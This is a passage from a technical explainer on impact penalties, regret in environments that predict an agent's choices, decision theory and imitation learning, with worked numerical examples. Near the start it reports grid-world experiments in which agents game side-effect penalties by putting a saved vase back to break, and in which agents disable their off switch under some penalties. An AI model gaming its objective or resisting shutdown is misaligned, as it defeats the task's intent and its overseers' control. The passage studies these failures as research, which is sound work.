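| The starting state | Every change since the start, whoever caused it | Preventing changes that others want |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Every difference the agent has made, for as long as it lasts | Undoing the good effects of the task |
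| The world if the agent had done nothing in the current step | The effects of each action, once | Ignoring harm that pausing would have caused anyway |

Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in small grid worlds, with 20 runs for each combination of baseline and penalty. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. The agent can get there just as quickly without touching the sushi. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three types of penalty made the agent take the sushi off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the desired behavior and 0 is interference, these agents scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

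The third type measured only whether the agent could still get back to the starting state. In this world that was impossible whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no effect on behavior. (It also failed in a different test, because it treated a box stuck in a corner as no worse than one the agent could still move.)

With the other two baselines, agents left the sushi alone, because the customer would have eaten it even without them. But comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. In a second grid world, a vase is moving toward the end of a belt, where it will break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Suppose, to simplify, that the penalty is 1 point for every step in which the world differs from the baseline. An agent that saves the vase at the start of a 20-step episode and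 then stands still loses 20 points and ends with 30. If it saves the vase, collects the 50 points and puts the vase back on the belt to break, it loses only a few points.

Agents in the experiment did this under several versions of the penalty. Versions that counted only irreversible losses avoided the problem, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so was never penalized. The way of measuring the difference therefore matters as well as the baseline. It also affected whether agents let people switch them off. When the baseline was a world without the agent's actions, agents disabled their off switch under some penalties that counted only losses, but not under those that counted any difference.

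The remaining baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in this step, starting from its present situation. In the simplified example, the agent loses 1 for saving the vase and keeps 49. From then on the baseline contains a safe vase, so the agent has no reason to put it back. Every agent with this baseline behaved as intended in both the sushi and vase worlds.

Comparing the two states directly would miss delayed harm. Placing a vase on the belt doesn't break it immediately, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare what would happen later from each state if the agent did nothing from then on. This requires a model that can predict those futures, and the agents in their experiments had a perfect one.

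Doing nothing can also cause harm. On a winding road, a car whose driver stops steering will crash. Compared with that baseline, a robot driver that spills coffee in the car has done no damage, so it receives no penalty. Following the road would be a better baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a default is hard to define without knowing the task.

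## When the environment predicts the agent's choice

Suppose a company tests two driving styles for its self-driving cars. Each morning, every test car picks the careful or the aggressive style at random, and careful driving does better because it prevents accidents and adds little time to trips. Other drivers don't know which style a car is using, so they treat it the same way on both kinds of day. But once the company sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut these cars off, and trips take much longer. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to introduce problems in which rewards depend directly on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it picks each action.

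The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or nothing if it predicted two-boxing. Whatever the predictor did, the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Yet one-boxers usually leave with $1,000,000, while two-boxers usually leave with $1,000.

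A predictor responds to the agent's current move before the agent makes it, whereas tit-for-tat responds to the previous move. With a predictor, it therefore matters even in a single round whether the comparator faces the same environment as the agent.

### When less regret means less reward

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give a version with small numbers. The environment knows the probability p that the agent will pick option A, but not how the agent's lottery will turn out. Option A pays 1/4 + p/2, and option B pays p/4 more than A. The agent's average reward is therefore

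1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4

Option B's reward is always at least as high as A's, so B is the best fixed action on the recorded rewards. The agent picks A with probability p and loses p/4 relative to B each time it does, so its average regret is p²/4.

| Probability of picking A | A pays | B pays | Agent earns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
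| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Reward and regret both rise with p, the probability that the agent picks A, so minimizing regret also minimizes reward. Over 10,000 rounds, an agent that always picks B earns 2,500 and has no regret, while an agent that always picks A earns 7,500 and has a regret of 2,500. No agent could earn the 10,000 that the second agent is compared with, because B pays 1 only when the environment predicts with certainty that the agent will pick A. An agent whose regret averages at most 0.01 per round can earn at most 0.39 per round. Using the ratio of the comparator's reward to the agent's, instead of the difference, doesn't help, because the ratio is also lowest at p = 0.

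The ranking changes if each alternative faces the predictions it would have caused. Always picking A then earns 0.75 per round and always picking B earns 0.25, so the agent that always picks A has no regret and the agent that always picks B has a regret of 0.5 per round.

In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld attributes the problem to the fact that ordinary regret evaluates actions, not the probabilities of choosing them. It compares A with B at the agent's current p, but never compares one value of p with another. If B paid as much as A at each p, every agent would have zero regret, even though always picking A would still earn three times as much as always picking B.

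### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

An environment that can predict an agent's choices can force the agent into high regret, which is why Hedge randomizes its choices. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, also from Oesterheld and colleagues, a safe option always pays 1/2. A risky option pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, picks the safe option, and 0 if it picks the risky one. A deterministic agent therefore never earns anything by choosing the risky option. Here are the results of 10,000 rounds for three deterministic agents.

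| How often the agent picks the safe option | Agent earns | Always safe | Always risky, on the recorded rewards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Half the rounds | 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Never | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

No deterministic agent can get its regret below 2,500. An agent that picks the safe option more than half the time falls more than 2,500 behind the risky option's recorded rewards, and one that picks it less than half the time falls more than 2,500 behind the safe option. The agent with the highest reward, 5,000, also has the highest regret, and reducing that regret to the minimum would halve its reward.

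The offer is also a problem for the standard theory of rational choice, which assumes that an agent can work out every fact relevant to its decision. If the agent knew what the risky option would pay, it would also know which option it was about to pick, and would then prefer the other one.

Randomization restores the no-regret guarantee if the environment can't predict the agent's coin flips. The environment can still run the agent's program, but only with separate coin flips. If the agent picks the safe option with probability q, the risky option now gives a reward of 1 with probability q. At q = 1/2, both options and the agent's random choice between them give an average reward of 1/2. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent's regret against the better option in hindsight averages only about 20, which is due to chance.

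But choosing by a fair coin earns 1/2 per round, the same as always picking the safe option. Picking the safe option three quarters of the time would earn more, 0.5625 per round, but would have a regret of about 0.19 per round, because the risky option would then pay 0.75 on average.

Oesterheld and colleagues accept that AI systems can almost always randomize unpredictably, since an opponent would need to know the machine's exact state as well as its code to predict their choices. But they don't think a theory of rational choice should depend on this, and they find it implausible to require randomization just to keep regret low.

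### Testing promises

Their alternative replaces experts with hypotheses and does not use the rewards of options the agent didn't choose. In each round, a hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward, such as "take the safe option and get 1/2". The agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get.

The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises a higher reward than the agent's estimate. The agent can test a hypothesis only in rounds where it does what the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is the total reward the agent received in those tests minus the total reward the hypothesis promised in them.

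Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, the record of that hypothesis at those rejections falls without limit.

Together, these requirements force the agent to take the safe option in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The hypothesis "take the safe option and get 1/2" is correct in every test, so its record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only a limited number of times. After that, the agent's estimate must be at least 1/2. Its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, so in the long run it must earn at least 1/2 per round, which it can do only by taking the safe option in nearly every round. The agent can keep rejecting "take the risky option and get 1" because every test of that hypothesis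 pays 0.

In the example with options A and B, a deterministic agent that picks A always gets 0.75, because the environment will have predicted that choice. The hypothesis "pick A and get 0.75" is therefore correct, and the agent learns to get 0.75 per round. For the same reason, such agents learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem. More generally, if an agent can easily identify an option that yields at least a certain reward whenever the agent takes it, the agent will average at least that reward in the long run.

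The agent needs the promises because it may test different hypotheses in different rounds. Suppose the agent picks one number from a list in each round and receives it as its reward. One hypothesis always recommends the largest number. Another recommends the smallest number above 1/2, or the largest number if none is above 1/2. If the agent tests the first hypothesis on the list 0.2, 0.4 and the second on the list 0.6, 0.9, the first earns 0.4 and the second earns 0.6, so the worse rule looks better. When hypotheses also make promises, the first one promises 0.4 on the first list and earns that amount. On the second list it promises 0.9, and the agent can't keep rejecting that promise without testing it.

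### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by running an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account of virtual money that starts at zero. It bids the reward it promises or its account balance, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward the agent earns. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses money until it can no longer win.

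A good hypothesis could also run out of money through bad luck, so every hypothesis receives a small allowance in each round. Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity, so that none is shut out forever, but the average total paid out per round must shrink to zero. For example, hypothesis number i can receive 1/(n × i²) in round n. The total for all hypotheses is then at most about 16 over the first 10,000 rounds. This total limits how much the agent can overestimate its rewards, so the average overestimate is at most about 0.0016 per round.

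The agent unavoidably needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. If a hypothesis had enough time to work out the agent's choice, it could always recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject it whenever its own estimate was below 1, but could never test it.

### Slow learning and many equilibria

All of these guarantees concern the long run, which can take billions of rounds to reach. In the example with options A and B, suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends B and reliably bids 0.25, and only the tenth recommends A. With the allowance above, the tenth needs about 40 billion rounds to save enough to outbid the first. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) reduces this to about 175 rounds, but it also gives more money to bad hypotheses, which raises the bound on the average overestimate over 10,000 rounds from 0.0016 to 0.033.

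The agent also has to keep trying hypotheses that have done badly, though less and less often. Oesterheld told Filan that if one of them recommends something disastrous, the agent will occasionally do it. The theory is also short-sighted, because the agent aims only for the current round's reward.

In games between two such agents, the requirements permit many different outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, a player who defects is sure of at least 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than 1 on average, some pair of these agents converges to that mixture or to one arbitrarily close to it. For example, both agents might always cooperate and earn 3 each, or one might always cooperate while the other defects every second round, which gives them averages of 1.5 and 4. No-regret learners, by contrast, end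 up defecting.

Whether the agents cooperate depends on how they are built. Two exact copies learn to cooperate, because whenever one defects, so does the other. If the hypotheses in one agent can defect independently of those in the other, cooperation can break down. Oesterheld said that the agents in his experiments generally learned to defect, though their hypotheses were simple and made no attempt to coordinate.

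### Whether it is fair to hold the prediction fixed

Philosophers disagree about which comparison is right in Newcomb's problem. Under causal decision theory, the agent should take the action that would cause the best results. That action is two-boxing, because the agent can't change what is already in the boxes. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should take the action with the highest expected reward conditional on taking it, which is one-boxing.

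*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow, 2019) presents the dispute as a choice between two comparisons. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and the transparent box contains $10,000. The table gives the average winnings for each choice, using the predictions that one-boxers and two-boxers would face over many games.

| | Predictions that one-boxers meet | Predictions that two-boxers meet |
|---|---|---|
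| Taking one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Taking both boxes | $910,000 | $110,000 |

An evidential decision theorist compares the one-boxer's $900,000 with the two-boxer's $110,000. A causal decision theorist compares the two choices within a column, where taking both boxes is always worth $10,000 more. External regret also compares choices within a column.

Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, defends the causal comparison. He argues that two-boxers never had the chance to take a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". To make the same point, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a dinner party where the host offers a five-star menu to people who have endorsed causal decision theory, and a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread to people who have endorsed evidential decision theory. The first group eats better, but this doesn't show that its theory is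 right. Schwarz thinks that comparing how well people do is relevant only if they all face the same choice.

The one-boxer in Gallow's paper replies that the players in Newcomb's problem face the same choice because they have the same options, information and goals, unlike the dinner guests, who have different menus. Before they choose, one-boxers can also expect to do better, so their success isn't luck. Lewis thought neither side could refute the other, and called the dispute a standoff.

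In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) try to settle the dispute with a case where the causal theory recommends a purchase that loses money on average, even though the agent could decline it. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

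At least one box must contain $3, so whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, he must think at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. By his own estimate, that box is worth at least $1.50 on average, and causal decision theory recommends buying it. But the box he buys will be full only 25% of the time, so he loses $0.25 on average. If he knows on Monday that he will face this offer on Tuesday, the theory recommends paying $0.20 to cancel it, although he could avoid any loss by not buying a box.

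A causal decision theorist can answer that the buyer should toss a coin that the seller can't predict. He would then find money half the time and gain $0.50 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond that the seller might detect the coin toss and empty both boxes. The causal theory would then advise against tossing the coin, and the buyer would be predictable again. A theory for AI systems should also cover programs that can't randomize and whose code the seller knows.

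Someone who chooses a program before the predictor examines it may not need to settle this dispute. At that point, causal decision theory also recommends committing to one-boxing, because the commitment can still affect what goes into the box. Both theories then support comparing programs by evaluating each one under the prediction it would cause.

### What reinforcement learning converges to

An AI system can become a two-boxer even if nobody programs it to follow causal decision theory. Bell and colleagues studied value-based reinforcement learning methods, such as Q-learning, in which the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value more and more often.

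In this version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5, where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing. An agent that always one-boxes earns 10 per round, and an agent that always two-boxes earns 5. If a learner one-boxes 90% of the time, its estimates of the payoffs will approach 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing, so it will two-box more often. This lowers the value of both actions, but two-boxing stays 5 points ahead.

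Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. Every action that a ratifiable policy uses is at least as good as any other action, given the rewards that arise under that policy. Such a policy therefore has no regret when the prediction is held fixed, much as a stable model has the lowest loss on the data it brings about. Always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem, so the learner can't converge to the best policy.

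The proof assumes that the learner's value estimates become accurate, which normally requires the learner to keep trying every action. A learner that stops exploring can settle on one-boxing because it never finds out that two-boxing would pay more.

A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveler chooses between two cities and earns 10 by avoiding Death, who predicts the traveler's policy. Choosing each city half the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. ε-greedy learners, a common type, pick the action with the highest estimate except for occasional random moves. They never use even odds, so they can't converge on this problem. Softmax learners, which give actions with higher estimates higher probabilities, can mix more evenly. In simulations of a similar problem, they reliably found the best policy if their randomness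 decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which softmax learners can't converge, even though it has a ratifiable policy.

Even if a learner's policy never settles, the share of rounds in which it takes each action may. Bell and colleagues study learners that nearly always take the action with the highest estimate. They show that if these shares settle, every action whose share stays above zero must be equally good when the agent always plays that action. The shares seem never to settle in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −10, and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the agent. In simulations of this game, ε-greedy learners kept switching the move they played most, at longer and longer intervals.

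These results cover simple learners in deliberately extreme problems, and Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to depend on the agent's policy only in part. One way to avoid the problem is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that picks the policy with the best worst-case reward. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box contains $10 or nothing. The agent followed the best policy, one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. At 90% accuracy, one-boxing earns $9 on average, compared with $2 for two-boxing. However, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't have to learn either from experience.

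## The agent's own situations or the expert's

Even in an environment that predicts nothing, an agent's actions affect which situations it faces next. A careful driver rarely has to deal with a skid, while a reckless one may have to often. A driver's induced distribution is the set of situations that arise when that driver is at the wheel, along with how often each one arises. Anyone who compares two drivers has to choose whose distribution to use.

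The choice matters most in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert called the demonstrator. Suppose a car trip has 100 steps, and the demonstrator earns 1 in each of them. The agent picks the demonstrator's action 99% of the time. If it ever picks a different action, the car goes into a ditch and the agent earns nothing from that step on. An evaluator could compare the agent with the demonstrator in three ways.

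| What the evaluator does | Agent's average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Shows the agent every situation from the demonstrator's trip and counts its errors | 1 |
| Puts the demonstrator into every situation from the agent's trip, for one step each, and compares rewards | 0.63 |
| Lets each of them drive the whole trip from the start | 37 |

When tested on the demonstrator's situations, the agent makes an average of 100 × 1% = 1 error. After each error the evaluator moves on to the next recorded situation, so no error affects what the agent faces next. When the agent drives the whole trip, the probability that it is in the ditch by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up over 100 steps gives an average of about 37 steps in the ditch.

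When the two are compared in the agent's situations, the demonstrator does better only in the step where the agent crashes. After that, both are in the ditch and earn nothing. The agent crashes on 63% of trips, so its average shortfall is 0.63.

This last comparison can count a failed agent as a success. An agent that drives into the ditch at the first opportunity has a shortfall of 1, whether the trip has 100 steps or a million, so it counts as no-regret even though it never reaches its destination. If the evaluator starts counting after the crash, the agent's regret is zero. Comparing whole trips avoids this problem because it amounts to policy regret with the demonstrator as the comparator.

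### Behavior cloning

Behavior cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. Someone records the demonstrator's situations and actions, and trains a model to predict the action from the situation. All the training examples come from the distribution of situations that the demonstrator's actions lead to, but in use the model faces the distribution that its own actions lead to.

Suppose the clone errs with probability ε per step in the demonstrator's situations, and a run has H steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved a year earlier:

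clone's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost + H²ε

The bound grows with the square of H because the clone has H chances to make its first error, and that error can lead to up to H lost steps. For the trip above, the bound is 100 lost steps, which rules out nothing because the trip has only 100 steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 10, and the clone loses 4.9 steps on average. If the trip is twice as long at that error rate, the average number of errors in the demonstrator's situations doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, but the average number of lost steps rises from 4.9 to 18.8.

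Errors can compound even if none of them is final. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before it. The program errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, but makes about 29 errors in 100 steps when it has to use its own previous prediction.

Ross and colleagues saw this problem in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. They trained a simple controller to imitate a human player's steering, using a small image of the screen as input. Training on more of the human's laps didn't make the kart fall off less often, because the laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from an error.

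### DAgger

To solve this problem, Ross and colleagues train the agent on situations that it gets into itself. Their algorithm is called DAgger, for "dataset aggregation":

1. The demonstrator drives, and behavior cloning produces a first model.
2. The current model drives, and the algorithm records the situations it reaches.
3. The demonstrator labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken there.
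4. The algorithm adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new model on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, it keeps the model that does best in a validation test.

On the floating track, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of DAgger, and never after 15. With an earlier method that mixed several models, it still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

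The quantity that DAgger tries to reduce is

average of ℓ(s, π) over situations s drawn from d(π)

where π is the model, d(π) is its induced distribution, and ℓ(s, π) is its loss in situation s, for example 1 if it disagrees with the demonstrator and 0 if it agrees. The loss has to use the model's own distribution because those are the situations in which the model will have to act. This makes training harder, since any change to the model also changes the situations. Without knowing how the environment works, no one can calculate d(π). The only way to sample it is to let the model drive.

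No-regret learning avoids this problem by treating each repetition as one round of an online learning problem, in which the alternatives are all the models the algorithm could train. In each round, the loss of any model is its average disagreement with the demonstrator in the situations that the round's current model reached. Training on all the data so far means choosing the model with the lowest total loss over past rounds. This rule is no-regret if the loss curves upward enough, because the best model then changes little from round to round.

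Suppose the best single model disagrees with the demonstrator in 2% of all situations collected, and DAgger's regret is 1% per round. The models that did the driving then disagreed in at most 3% of situations on average, so at least one of them disagreed in at most 3% of the situations it reached itself.

The regret in this argument is external, since the best single model is scored without driving. This isn't a problem here, because the argument uses that model's loss only to bound the losses of the models that did drive. But the guarantee is useful only if some model can imitate the demonstrator well in all the situations collected, including those that only a bad driver gets into.

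The effect of a disagreement on total cost depends on whether the demonstrator could recover from it. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. A model with error rate ε in its own situations then has a total cost at most uHε above the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator can always get the car back on the road within five steps, an error rate of 1% adds at most 5 to the total cost over 100 steps. If even the demonstrator can't get the car out of the ditch, u can be as large as H, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

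The demonstrator can also choose some of the actions in early rounds. Ross and colleagues tried this in Super Mario Bros., where clones often got stuck against obstacles because the demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them. With DAgger, the average distance per stage was 2,980 out of about 4,250. It rose to 3,030 when the planner acted half the time in the second round, a quarter in the third, and so on. Ross and colleagues suggest that, without the planner's help, the early models had filled the data with examples of Mario stuck in the same place.

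### When asking the demonstrator doesn't help

When errors can't be repaired, no algorithm can in general avoid a shortfall that grows with the square of the number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent with N demonstrations of H steps each, in an environment with S possible situations, where the right action in a situation may differ from step to step. For every algorithm, there is such an environment in which the agent falls short of the demonstrator on average by at least about SH²/N or H, whichever is smaller.

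In their example, the demonstrator's action always leads to a new situation drawn at random, and any other action leads to a dead end with no further reward. Some situations are so rare that the demonstrations probably don't include them at a given step, so the agent has to guess which action to take. With 10 situations, 10,000 demonstrations and 100 steps, the formula gives a loss of 10 points out of 100, ignoring constants. With 200 steps, it gives a loss of 40 out of 200.

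The lower bound also holds if the agent can ask the demonstrator for advice during N practice runs, as in DAgger. If it ignores the advice, it lands in the dead end and learns nothing more in that run. If it follows the advice, it collects the same data a demonstration would give it. Behavior cloning achieves the same rate without asking for advice, so DAgger can't improve on it in the worst case.

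Knowing exactly how each action changes the situation, for example from an accurate simulator, does help, because the agent can plan its way back after an error. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that the rate then falls to SH^(3/2)/N. In the example with 100 steps, that is a loss of 1 point instead of 10. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do better than H^(3/2)/N in general once there are at least three situations.

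### Counting whole runs instead of steps

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behavior cloning often does much better than the square suggests. Foster, Block and Misra train the clone with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models. The loss for each recorded action is ln(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that action. It is 0.7 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for 1%.

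Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and one of M candidate models matches it exactly. After n demonstrations, the clone's shortfall is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

8R × ln(2M/δ)/n

where R is the highest total reward a run can give. With 1,000 candidate models and 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is less than 1% of R with 95% probability, however many steps a run has. If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals H, so the bound grows in proportion to H instead of H².

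The proof uses the probability that the agent and the demonstrator disagree at least once in a run. This probability is the same whichever of them is driving, because they go through the same situations until they first disagree, so it can be measured from recordings of the demonstrator alone. The shortfall can't exceed R times this probability. In the example with the ditch, the agent disagrees at least once in 63% of runs, so the shortfall can be at most 63, and it was actually 37. An evaluator who has only recordings can learn more from the share of runs without errors than from the share of correct steps.

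This is consistent with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues. Their agent may need a separate rule for every step, so the number of candidate models grows exponentially with H. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to H, which makes the bound quadratic in H again. Foster and colleagues point out that nearly all practical systems use the same parameters at every step. They prove that, for such systems, no algorithm can beat a rate of H/n in general, even if it can question the demonstrator and every error is easy to repair.

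In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall, as a share of the total reward, didn't grow with the length of the run. But if the demonstrator sometimes acts at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H² again. The candidate models must also include a good copy of the demonstrator. In the kart test, the human demonstrator probably sometimes acted at random, and the very simple controller probably couldn't copy them well, which may be why DAgger helped so much there.

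### Asking a mentor

DAgger lets the agent make its errors in practice runs, which is not acceptable for a surgical robot. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor before it acts. In each round t it gets an input xₜ and either chooses an action yₜ itself or does what the mentor would do. The payoff μₜ is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of getting through the whole game, and the agent's regret is

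Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action for xₜ) − Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

Plaut and colleagues require the agent's total regret to shrink to zero as the game gets longer, and they require the agent to ask for help in an ever smaller share of rounds. Low average regret would not be enough, because an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has less than a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds safely.

In general, no algorithm can do both, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. It becomes possible if the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that an agent could learn in an ordinary online problem, and if advice for one input is nearly as safe for similar inputs. The algorithm uses an ordinary learner to predict the mentor's action. The agent takes that action if the mentor has already chosen it for a similar input, and otherwise asks the mentor.

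Both products in the formula use the agent's inputs, so the comparison again puts the mentor in situations the agent got into. The formula penalizes driving into the ditch, because the payoff in that round is low. But suppose the agent turns onto an icy road where even the mentor would probably crash. If the turn itself is safe, it adds nothing to the agent's regret.

A follow-up, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, removes this weakness by letting the mentor and the agent each start from the beginning. The regret is then the sum of two parts:

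- State-based regret is the mentor's reward in the mentor's own situations minus the mentor's reward in the agent's situations.
- Action-based regret is the mentor's reward in the agent's situations minus the agent's reward.

On the 100-step trip, with the demonstrator as the mentor, these are 100 − 63.4 = 36.6 and 63.4 − 62.8 = 0.6. Nearly all of the agent's regret comes from the situations it ends up in, and a comparison made in those situations leaves that part out.

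The same algorithm also works for this stricter standard. If the difference between the mentor's and the agent's summed payoffs in the catastrophe problem is at most r, the new regret over T rounds is at most (T + 1) × r. This is because the agent never sees any payoffs, so the catastrophe guarantee holds for all payoff functions that meet the similarity condition. These include functions that measure how likely an action is to lead to icy roads, or to any other set of situations. An agent that does well on all of them must end up in nearly the same situations as the mentor.

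The guarantee is weak when inputs have many features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on regret over T rounds is T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)) for inputs with d features. For a million rounds, the bound is about 32,000 with one feature and 530,000 with ten. The guarantee also requires the agent to measure the similarity between situations perfectly, which no current system can do.

### Advice that people can ignore

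In the examples so far, only the agent's own errors lead to situations that the demonstrator never showed. If the agent gives advice, the people it advises can also cause such situations. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, use the example of a navigation app that learns from an earlier version how to direct a group of drivers. They compare the two versions in two ways:

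- The value gap is how much worse off a driver can be with the new app than with the old one when everyone follows its directions.
- The regret gap is the most any driver could gain by ignoring the new app, minus the most any driver could gain by ignoring the old one.

A new app can copy every direction in the records and still have a large regret gap. Suppose that a driver who follows either app earns 0.5 per day, and that no driver in the records took a certain shortcut. When a driver takes it, the old app sends other cars the same way, and the driver earns only 0.4 per day. The new app never learned to send other cars there, so the shortcut stays empty and the driver earns 0.9. Over 100 days, the value gap is 0. But a driver gains nothing by ignoring the old app and 40 by ignoring the new one, so the regret gap is 40.

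Tang and colleagues prove that even unlimited records can't rule this out, because they don't show what the old app would have done in the situations that disobedient drivers would cause. One of their solutions, BLADES, queries the demonstrator about those situations, much as DAgger does for the agent's own errors. Another, MALICE, assumes that the demonstrator visits every situation at least occasionally, and gives more weight to the rare ones. With both methods, the regret gap grows only in proportion to the length of the run if errors are easy to repair.

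### Language models that learn from their own text

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its situation at each step is the text so far. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The student usually trains on text that the teacher wrote, which is behavior cloning, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any errors. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

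*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) applies the quadratic bound to this case, so the error can grow with the square of the text's length, which is the right worst case for the number of bad tokens. But the probability that the student ever departs from the teacher grows at most linearly with length, by the earlier argument about first disagreements.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next token. The student adjusts its probabilities toward the teacher's. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) traces the idea to imitation learning and the work of Ross and colleagues. The method gives more detailed feedback than training on final answers. In an example from *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, a student trained on final answers learns that "21" is wrong, but not which step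 of its calculation was wrong.

On-policy distillation relies on the teacher giving good advice in the student's situations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Meet Students Where They Are* by having teachers complete students' partial solutions to competition mathematics problems.

| Share of the solution written by the student | Qwen3-4B as teacher | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as teacher |
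|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% correct | 46.6% correct |
| Half | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 36.5% |

A teacher that solves most problems by itself can therefore be a poor guide once a student has started badly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test lacks a control in which teachers continue their own half-finished solutions, so some of the decline may be due to the length of the text or the difficulty of continuing from the middle.

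They then trained the teachers to reach correct answers from students' unfinished solutions. Qwen3-4B's accuracy when it started from half a solution rose from 28.9% to 49.9%, although its accuracy on fresh problems fell by 6.6 points. Its student solved 12.5% of problems before distillation, 31.5% after learning from the original teacher, and 35.3% after learning from the retrained one. The DeepSeek teacher's student improved by only 0.6 points with ordinary on-policy distillation, but by 3.7 points when it learned from the retrained teacher.

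Training on the student's own text is not always necessary. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that well-tuned training on teachers' text can match on-policy distillation when one student learns from several teachers. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that on-policy distillation works only if the student and teacher reason in compatible ways and the teacher can do something the student hasn't already learned.

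### Recorded runs and live runs

Evaluators of AI agents face the same choice of situations. In a recorded test, they show the agent each situation from a human's run and check whether it picks the human's action. In a live test, the agent acts and then has to handle the situations its actions lead to. Mind2Web, a benchmark for agents that use websites on a person's behalf, uses recorded sessions, while Online-Mind2Web uses live websites.

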